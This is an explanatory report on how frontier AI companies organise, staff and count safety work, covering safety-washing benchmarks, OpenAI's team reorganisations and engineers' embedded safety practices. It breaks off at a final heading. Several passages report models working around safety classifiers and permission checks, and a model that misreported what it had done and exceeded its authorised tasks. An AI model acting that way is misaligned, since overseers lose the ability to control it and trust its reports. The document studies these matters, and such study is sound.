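# Who performs safety work in AI companies and how it is counted

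## What counts as safety work and what can be counted

A few companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Each employs people whose whole job is to keep those models from doing harm, but engineers, researchers, lawyers and security staff elsewhere in the same companies do some of that work too. No company publishes a full account of who does how much. Outsiders who want to measure safety effort therefore have to decide what qualifies as safety work and then count something they can see, such as staff or papers.

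Safety work here means work meant to find, prevent or reduce harm from an AI system, whoever does it and whatever their job title. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes a similar test for research, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broader test includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Many people in the field talk about safety more narrowly, as concerned only with catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering, and the paper argues against both views. The definition affects the count, because an engineer who spends a year reducing bias in a model's answers is a safety worker under the broad definition but not under the catastrophe-only one.

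### Safety work at each step of making a model

A company first chooses the text its model will learn from. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released that September, the company mixed public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models. Staff then cleaned and filtered the mix. Removing instructions for making a weapon is safety work, unlike removing duplicate pages, but the same data engineer may do both. Data staff can also add text to make a model safer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding synthetic documents to an existing training mix improved a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to behave as its developers intend. The method needed no new algorithm and had only a marginal effect on general ability.

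Pretraining comes next, the long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has written a template for company safety policies called *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In the template, risk assessment begins when pretraining does, and the developer runs light tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each later training phase, and before new teams get access to the model. The infrastructure engineers who run the training system are the natural candidates to build these tests into it, and they may also have to secure it. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that raising the security of the environments where it trains and tests models had taken "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research.

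Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic used this stage to align Claude's behaviour with its "constitution", a document setting out the values the company wants Claude to have. Researchers design the training. Crowd workers, whom Anthropic reaches through outside platforms, choose between two answers, test for safety problems and try to provoke bad behaviour. A count of Anthropic's employees would normally leave out these crowd workers.

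Companies evaluate models during training and more intensively before release. Anthropic tested for hacking ability, misaligned behaviour, help with biological and chemical weapons, and much else. Some tests used a "helpful-only" version of the model with no safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for others. A biologist may write the questions, and a software engineer may build the system that runs them thousands of times.

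Some safeguards are programs separate from the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but their safeguards block different things. Machine-learning engineers train the classifiers that detect dangerous requests, and product engineers connect them to the service. The work includes deciding how many mistaken refusals of harmless requests to accept. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose to block cybersecurity requests broadly, accepting that this would also block some harmless uses.

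Someone then has to decide whether to release the model. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company compares the model with risk tiers set in advance. If the remaining risk is too high, it does not deploy the model without further protections. If the risk is acceptable, staff, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group, write down why and what conditions might invalidate their reasoning. Those who may propose changes to the framework include the heads of two safety departments (Safety Systems and Preparedness), as well as the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel.

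Companies monitor models during internal use and after release. Anthropic found, by monitoring internal use, that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Finding such cases takes data engineers and analysts as well as alignment researchers.

Incident response comes last, after something has gone wrong. OpenAI says it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators or the press, among other sources. Response teams look for the root cause and contain the damage, and the company then determines whether it has a duty to report. A support agent who recognises a dangerous pattern in a complaint and passes it on has done safety work, but hardly anyone would list that agent as safety staff.

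### Teams and titles

A dedicated safety team is one whose main assigned purpose is safety work. Embedded safety work is done by people whose team has another main purpose, such as training models or building products. A red team, which attacks a model to find its failures, is usually a dedicated safety team. A data engineer who filters out weapons instructions does embedded work unless they are on a dedicated safety team, which they may well be.

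Job titles often do not show whether someone does safety work. Anthropic gives both researchers and engineers the title "member of technical staff". One might spend the year studying deception in models, another might make training runs faster, and a third might do some of each. Someone counting from professional profiles or a paper's author list cannot tell them apart. More specific titles are of limited help, because a good deal of safety work goes on under names like evaluations infrastructure, preparedness, trust and safety, or compliance.

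### The boundary problem

Even a complete record of what everyone did would leave hard cases, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. The standard example is training a model to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared OpenAI's InstructGPT models with the older GPT-3. On a test of truthfulness, the new models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt told them to be respectful, but showed no improvement on bias. People also preferred their answers, which is what a business selling the model would want. The new models did worse on some other tasks, a loss the paper called an "alignment tax". A company could therefore argue for counting all of its post-training staff as safety staff, or none of them.

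A second difficulty is that "safety work" covers quite different jobs. Alignment researchers study whether a model will do what its developers intend. Misuse-prevention staff try to stop people from using it to do harm, and security staff keep intruders from stealing it. Policy staff write the rules for release and deal with governments. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) confines safety to unintended harm in non-adversarial conditions, which would exclude most security and misuse work. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, treats encrypting model weights and screening employees as part of managing the same severe risks that its evaluations test for. Under this broader definition, guarding the weights of a model that could help build a weapon counts as safety work but guarding the payroll system does not, though many security engineers presumably do both.

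### The "Safetywashing" test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), a group led from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to settle part of the boundary problem by measurement. In *Safetywashing*, they asked whether benchmarks (standard sets of scored questions or tasks) presented as tests of safety were measuring a model's general capability instead. If they were, a company could train a bigger model and announce its higher "safety" score as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

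The method has three steps. The team took *m* language models and *b* ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and put the scores in a table *B* with one row per model. They standardised each column to mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the direction along which the models differed most, *PC*₁, and each model's position along it became its capabilities score:

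Capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)*ᵢ*

The capabilities score captured 70.8% of the variation in the 26 chat models' results across 12 benchmarks. The last step was to compute the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every safety score oriented so that higher meant safer. Spearman correlation compares rankings. A value of 100% means the two orders are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

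| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions on long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
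| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the team called anything under 40% low. By that threshold, about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. More capable models did worse on the measures in the bottom rows. They were more sycophantic and had more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon.

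The correlations are calculated across different models, so they do not show whether a particular technique made a particular model safer. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It correlated at 95.5% with plain accuracy across chat models, yet it may be quite adequate for comparing two techniques on one model. A possible objection to the whole paper is that researchers should hold the model fixed, but Ren and colleagues reply that such norms have tended to erode once a benchmark becomes popular. They add that a low correlation does not prove a benchmark is good.

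They also described "safety by association", in which people accept research as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher released it. Anyone who counts safety papers by who wrote them risks making the same mistake.

Later work found that the correlation between safety scores and general capability can depend on how a benchmark is scored. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four safety benchmarks for agents (models that act through software tools), run on up to 22 models from 2024–25. One of the four, R-Judge, tests whether a model can judge if a recorded series of actions was unsafe. Its scores had a correlation of 0.71 with a general-knowledge exam when measured by balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when measured by how often the model recognised harmless records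 as harmless. The second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models, which is a good reason to distrust small samples. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

Two reviews of agent research are consistent with this. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) concluded that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than capability growth would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which covered 40 benchmarks, noted preliminary reports that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. "Around half" is therefore best read as a finding about one set of benchmarks and the models of 2024. The general point that a safety score can rise for reasons unrelated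 to safety work still holds.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) nevertheless builds on the test, proposing a fund that would pay only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a threshold. The same test can't sort employees, because most of their work never produces a benchmark score. Anyone counting safety staff has to go by the purpose of their work, and so relies on someone's description of that purpose, often the company's own.

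### Inputs, outputs and results

Wherever the boundary of safety work is drawn, there are three places to measure it. One is inputs, meaning the people, hours and computing power a company puts in. Computing power used for safety research is unavailable for research on stronger models or for paying customers, because all three compete for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that gives 5% of its computing power to safety research, 50% to research on stronger models and 45% to customers. Those shares are the paper's starting assumptions and do not describe any actual company.

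Outputs, such as papers, code and evaluations, are easier to see than inputs, but an output may have no effect. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports interviews with people who had built safety benchmarks, many of whom did not know whether anyone was using their work. The interviews also indicated that practitioners in industry run safety evaluations without benchmarks, so a good deal of effort may leave no public output.

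Results, meaning reductions in harm, are what everyone wants from safety work, but they are the hardest thing to observe. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how bad each failure is. They point out that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. After the adjustment, these similar rates became estimates of roughly 1 and 7 unrefused requests per 100,000 queries.

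*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that safety research has to show what nobody can make a system do, whereas ordinary AI research shows what a system can do. The result of good safety work may be that nothing happens, which is hard to credit to a person or a team. In practice, people count inputs and outputs, but either can grow for years without any change in harm.

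### Headcount, FTE and safety share

Headcount is the number of people assigned to a category, however much time each spends on it. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is the working time of one full-time person, so two people at half time make one FTE. Safety share is safety work as a fraction of a stated total. A hypothetical company has 1,000 full-time staff, including 40 in a dedicated safety team and 60 engineers on other teams who spend a quarter of their time on safety.

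- Headcount: 40 + 60 = 100 people
- FTE: (40 × 1) + (60 × 0.25) = 55
- Safety share of all staff time: 55 ÷ 1,000 = 5.5%

Counting only the dedicated team gives 4%. Counting all 100 people against the company's 400 technical staff, instead of its whole staff, gives 25%. All of these figures are correct. Definitions of the team also vary. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, has its own definition of a "technical safety team".

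The total headcount used to calculate a company's safety share needs as much scrutiny as the count of safety staff. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that sales and related roles had grown in a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open positions at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. These are not shares of current staff, because postings describe the people a company hopes to hire, and one posting may lead to ten hires or none. But if the invented company hired 500 salespeople and changed nothing else, its safety share would fall from 5.5% to 3.7%, even though the same people would be doing the same safety work.

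## How AI companies divide safety work between safety teams and other staff

The hypothetical company has 40 people on a dedicated safety team and 60 engineers who spend a quarter of their time on safety. Whom they report to affects how early safety staff see a new model and whether anyone listens when they want to hold it back. It also affects how many safety staff outsiders count, because outsiders can usually see a named department with its own head but can't see a specialist who works among the product engineers.

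AI companies use four main arrangements, and most large companies mix them.

| Arrangement | Who does the safety work | To whom they report | How they can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety organisation | Dedicated safety teams | A head of safety outside research and product | The head of safety takes the objection straight to top management |
| Safety teams under the head of research | Dedicated safety teams, close to model training | The executive who is also responsible for building the model | That executive has to accept the objection or pass it up |
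| Specialists placed in other teams | Safety specialists working beside engineers | The manager of a product or research team | They persuade their manager or go over the manager's head |
| No separate team | Engineers and researchers, alongside their other work | Their ordinary managers | Someone on the project has to notice the problem and speak up |

None of these arrangements, by itself, lets safety staff stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A researcher who wants a delay has to convince the advisory group, which then has to convince executives who are also responsible for selling the product. The reporting line matters mostly because it determines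 how many people a warning must pass through and what other responsibilities they have.

### OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has tried several of these arrangements in three years. In 2023 it announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. The company pledged 20% of its computing power to the effort. The same year it created the Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, to test its most advanced models for catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. A Safety Systems department also worked on making the company's models safe.

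Superalignment lasted less than a year before OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders left. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI moved Madry to a job focused on AI reasoning that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that, by his estimate, roughly 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) and only about 16 remained. He said people had given up individually rather than in a coordinated walkout.

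The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists the later closures in order. The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The Mission Alignment team, which The Next Web calls Superalignment's successor, lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the new title of "chief futurist". The Safety Systems department remained throughout, led by Lilian Weng until 2024 and then by Johannes Heidecke. OpenAI mostly closed the teams with the longest-term focus and kept the department that worked most closely on the models it was selling.

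In July 2026 the reorganisation reached Safety Systems too. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, reported for WIRED on a staff memo from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, whose role expanded to vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint writes that Glaese reports to Chen, and considers this chain of command more important than the number of safety leaders who have left.

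Chen told staff the reason was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them on far shorter cycles, so "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." In a statement to WIRED, Chen added that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development and have an earlier, more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches.

When finished models arrive more often, a safety department must either delay them or test each one less. Moving its staff into the training process can avoid that choice if problems show up early enough in training to fix. A company could also release models less often. Chen did not suggest this in the passages WIRED published, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 that same week while acknowledging that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour. By November its position had shifted, and OpenAI's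 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and handed the team's subjects, such as biological risk and cyber risk, to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, an article for The Next Web that the outlet later updated with the denial, points out that the two sides agree on the arrangement but disagree about whether it still amounts to a team. Constantin originally complained that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's answer only partly addresses this, because Jain can see across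 the subjects but may not have staff whose job is to consider them together.

Several people with safety or ethics jobs left OpenAI that summer. By mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Heidecke, Achiam, the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar. The exits are hard to interpret as a judgment about safety alone, because senior commercial executives were also leaving and one unnamed source told Axios that people saw the departures as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Bakalar's exit may still have left an unusually large gap for a single departure, since Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes Bakalar as reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

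At the end of September, soon after the merger, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had been less truthful than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to perform. Jain, by then head of Safety Systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

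OpenAI's cancelled launch is the best evidence that a company can still stop a launch on safety grounds when its safety staff report to research. But it is only one case, and OpenAI was under unusual pressure that month. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) notes that OpenAI was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents and had just apologised for hacking Australian government websites. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. This pressure might have led OpenAI to hold the model back regardless of whom its safety staff reported to. The model's fault was also partly commercial, because customers do not want an assistant that misreports its own work.

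Madry returned to OpenAI in October, five months after leaving. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked for his help with questions about the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should shape OpenAI's strategy. So a former head of Preparedness now works on safety with the chief scientist, apparently outside the teams that Chen put under Glaese.

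OpenAI's November account of its process describes when a model needs a safety review but does not name the team that carries out each one. A model needs one review before it can move from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. The company says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

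### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba

Anthropic has several named safety teams. Alignment Science studies whether models behave as intended, Interpretability examines their inner workings, the Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous abilities, and Safeguards works against misuse. Under the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and none of the safety teams has authority over releases. The company gave the officer post to Jared Kaplan, who was already its chief science officer. Judging by who signs off, safety looks more like a function under research than the separate organisation the team names suggest.

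Anthropic has had public resignations despite its arrangement. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, left in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026).

Google DeepMind has dedicated safety teams with councils above them. In 2024 its AGI Safety and Alignment team worked mainly on risks from future systems, while a Gemini Safety team trained the company's current models to behave safely. In April 2025 the company described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. Members of such councils usually have another main job, so a count of dedicated safety staff would miss them, even though their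 opinions may determine what those staff can do.

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members into the group that builds generative AI products. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company, but a count of staff by team name would have fallen to zero that month.

At Alibaba, both the Qwen team and the company-wide security staff work on safety. The Qwen team builds the company's language models and also makes safeguards for them. In 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of models that label prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. The security staff do their own research on making language models safer, so a count limited to the Qwen team would leave them out. Outsiders cannot tell whether either group could hold back a release.

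### xAI and "everyone's job is safety"

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, has made the clearest public argument for having no separate safety team. In February 2026, at least 11 engineers and two co-founders left xAI in about a week. One of the co-founders, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety there, according to Fortune (2026).

Field interviewed former xAI employees for The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* One, who asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, said that many people at the company were disillusioned by its focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company." According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, that person added that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and had pushed to make the model less restricted. Musk said that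 some of the departures were part of a restructuring meant to "improve speed of execution". When accused of dismantling the safety department, he replied on X that everyone's job is safety, a remark used as the headline of MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026).

There is a serious case for making all engineers responsible for the safety of what they build, because they can change the system. When a company has a safety department, an engineer who notices something odd can report it and forget about it, and a manager can stop considering safety once the department approves. A department may also exist largely to reassure outsiders. For shared responsibility to work, the company has to give engineers time for safety and reward them for it, and someone senior has to answer for failures.

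The evidence from xAI is not encouraging. The former employees are few and mostly anonymous, and people who leave a company are not a fair sample of its staff. But *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) also mentions the global scrutiny that followed when people used Grok to create more than a million sexualised images. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company. According to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), Kim claims to have complained repeatedly to supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety, and to have lost the job in September 2025, shortly before a planned presentation on the subject to the company's leaders. If these allegations are true, one engineer treated safety as part of the job but had no head of safety to take the complaint to when supervisors disagreed.

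### The case for embedded staff

Safety staff embedded in development teams can act while a decision is still easy to change. By the time a separate safety team gets a finished model to test, the company has already paid for training and may have announced a release date.

Early access for safety teams can matter a lot when a company is choosing a model's internal design. Current reasoning models work through a problem in written steps, which researchers can read for signs of bad behaviour. Three OpenAI safety researchers (Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang) said they had warned colleagues that possible new designs could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. A safety team that first saw such a model a few weeks before launch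 could measure the problem, but it would be too late to choose another design.

The other advantage is knowledge of the system. The engineer who built a training environment knows which shortcuts it allows and which of its logs are unreliable. A reviewer from another department has to know enough to ask about them. This knowledge goes out of date quickly when a company trains new models at the pace Chen described.

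### The case for a separate team

A separate safety team can spend months on a risk that no current product poses, because others can't easily claim its time. An engineer who has both a launch on Friday and an open-ended safety question will usually work on the launch, and the engineer's manager will usually prioritize it too.

Independence matters most when people disagree. If a specialist inside a product team thinks a model needs three more weeks of testing and the manager does not, the manager decides, and the chief executive may never hear about the disagreement. If the specialist belongs to another department, the two departments have to settle the matter or take it to someone above both of them, so people outside the product team at least learn of it. In The Next Web's coverage of the July merger, critics say that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a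 product than one that reports separately. Jain said of the cancelled Astra release that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and the reporting line determines who makes that trade-off.

A separate safety team also gives regulators and board members someone to hold responsible. They can ask the head of safety why a test did not happen, but if safety is everyone's job, there may be nobody in particular to ask.

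A separate department does not guarantee independence, however. OpenAI fired the safety researchers Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The three dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Employees of a safety team depend on the company for their jobs just as product engineers do. Some of the independence may have to come from outside, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have started letting METR staff work inside the company. But METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share, and Anthropic's agreement excludes information on the design of its models.

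Whether a company should embed safety specialists in research teams or keep them separate depends a lot on how safety work fails. If specialists usually discover dangers too late, the company should place them closer to the training of models. If they discover dangers in time but managers overrule them, moving them closer to those managers will make things worse. There are public examples of complaint, dismissal and delay, but nobody outside the companies has the internal records of warnings that would show which failure is more common. A company can guard against both by embedding most of its specialists and keeping a small group outside research to review their conclusions, though this duplicates some work and probably slows releases.

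### Robinson's essay and OpenAI's reply

David Robinson doubts that the organisation chart is the main problem. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework*, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In early October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

Robinson criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems and strengthening safeguards as problems appear. In passages that Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes, he traces this practice to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence and expect to solve each problem when it comes. Robinson thinks this approach is no longer safe, because a company may not get a second chance after losing control of a very capable system.

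A former OpenAI safety employee wants AI companies to run "like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* covers this proposal at the greatest length. He also calls for companies to use the safety expertise of other industries, and for new science to show that more capable models will make safe choices when nobody is watching.

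OpenAI disputed the charge. A spokesperson said that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). The company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring, to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

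The cancelled Astra release supports OpenAI's position, because the company found the fault in its own tests before the public had the model. Pausing after an incident is weaker evidence, because it fits Robinson's description of a company that fixes things after they go wrong. Robinson saw many launches up close, but his judgement about care and culture is difficult to check from outside.

Robinson's job complicates the case for a separate team. He worked in Safety Systems, a dedicated department, and still found that his work had to keep up with the company's launches. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for a change in thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. A dedicated team that mainly produces a report for every launch may have little more free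 time than the engineers do.

### What a reorganisation does to the count

A reorganisation can change a company's apparent safety effort without changing the work. Suppose managers at the invented company of 1,000 people move 15 of the 40 dedicated safety staff into product teams, where they continue to do safety work full time. The dedicated team shrinks from 4% of staff to 2.5%, but the safety headcount is still 100 and the time spent on safety work is still 55 FTE.

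Suppose that a year later the new managers have those 15 people spend half their time on ordinary product work. Safety work drops by 7.5 FTE to 47.5, or from 5.5% of all staff time to 4.75%. The dedicated team is still 25 people and the headcount is still 100. Someone tracking the size of the team would miss this drop, after reporting a steep fall the year before, when the amount of safety work hadn't changed.

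OpenAI's Preparedness team could be a real case of the first step. Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job when the company divided up the team's subjects. It is unknown whether the second step followed. Kokotajlo's estimate for 2024 differs because it covers people who stopped doing the work at OpenAI altogether. Even so, the field could have lost less than OpenAI did, since people who leave one AI company often do similar work at another. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

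Reorganisations also take up working time, as staff hand over projects and learn what a new boss wants. A headcount would not show this lost time either. Some OpenAI employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

A reorganisation reveals more about who has authority than about how much safety work is done. The July memo shows who would hear a safety objection first, that this person also had research to run, and that Chen thought work was poorly coordinated under the old arrangement. Finding out whether OpenAI did more or less safety work after the merger would require comparing how the same people spent their time in, for example, June and October. OpenAI has published no such figures.

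## What engineers outside safety teams do about safety

Most of what researchers know about embedded safety work comes from interviews about "responsible AI", which covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Most of the interviewees are anonymous employees of technology firms, and it is unclear how many, if any, work on frontier models. The studies are therefore better evidence of why people take up or drop safety tasks than of how much safety work they do.

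### Volunteers

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, all of whose work affected machine-learning products and touched on responsible AI. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and fourteen did it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models headed for release.

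A count of dedicated staff would have missed all 11 volunteers. But the researchers found their interviewees through contacts and recommendations and looked for people already doing responsible AI work, so the sample can't show how many ordinary engineers volunteer.

Volunteering could hurt a career. Some volunteers did not know how to fit the work into their performance reviews, which mostly rewarded things like revenue. Others tried to describe it in their managers' terms, for example by arguing that fixing a problem is cheaper before launch than after. Whether anyone listened often depended on seniority. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical problems, but found it hard to communicate between that team and the managers who made decisions.

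### Why launches usually come first

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former responsible AI staff at technology companies. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI, and the researchers included them to learn how people in such roles viewed ethics staff.

Product teams were mostly friendly and agreed that the work mattered, but said they had no time for it before launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and much of the money, so an ethics specialist who wanted new data or a fairness test had to persuade them to pay for it. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would mean a delay.

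The companies also measured success in ways that made safety hard to defend. One intern's job was to show that a company would lose more money by ignoring harm than by slowing down its platform. The intern never saw evidence strong enough to convince anyone. The intern also had three bosses in three months because of reorganisations, and could not find out what earlier staff had tried.

One specialist, whom the researchers call Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This may be a good way to get safety work done, but anyone who later searches a company's records for safety terms will miss the work.

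Another interviewee left a company partly to avoid becoming the person who had to tell teams to cancel a launch and had no protection against the consequences. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have had more grievances than their colleagues, or less to fear.

### Responsibility that belongs to someone else

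Engineers can also leave a problem alone because they believe it is someone else's responsibility. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems at companies, in universities and on open-source projects. The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always saw dealing with it as a job for someone outside their own team.

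Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can build and use without knowing how the other parts work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes problems outside an engineer's own part seem like somebody else's. One engineer who built a machine-translation demonstration from existing components did not see checking it for bias as part of his job. He expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the client who deployed the system was ultimately responsible. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users.

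All but one of the 27 people in the study were men, and it concentrates on supply chains that cross several organisations. A frontier company does far more of the work itself, so its engineers could in principle ask colleagues what happens to their component. But they still divide the work into modules. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's literature review, lists modularity as one of four common barriers, along with a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

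Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. Earlier research had described product managers as gatekeepers, because engineers and ethics specialists saw them as the people who decide whether to ship. Some of the managers interviewed relied on other teams to bring problems to them, and one trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool as responsible.

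An engineer may assume that the product manager will decide, while the product manager assumes that an engineer or a compliance team would have raised any problem. Both may be acting in good faith. Some managers may not know whether their company has a team for such problems. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. The ten were personal contacts of the researchers, so this evidence is anecdotal.

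### What safety staff do not hear

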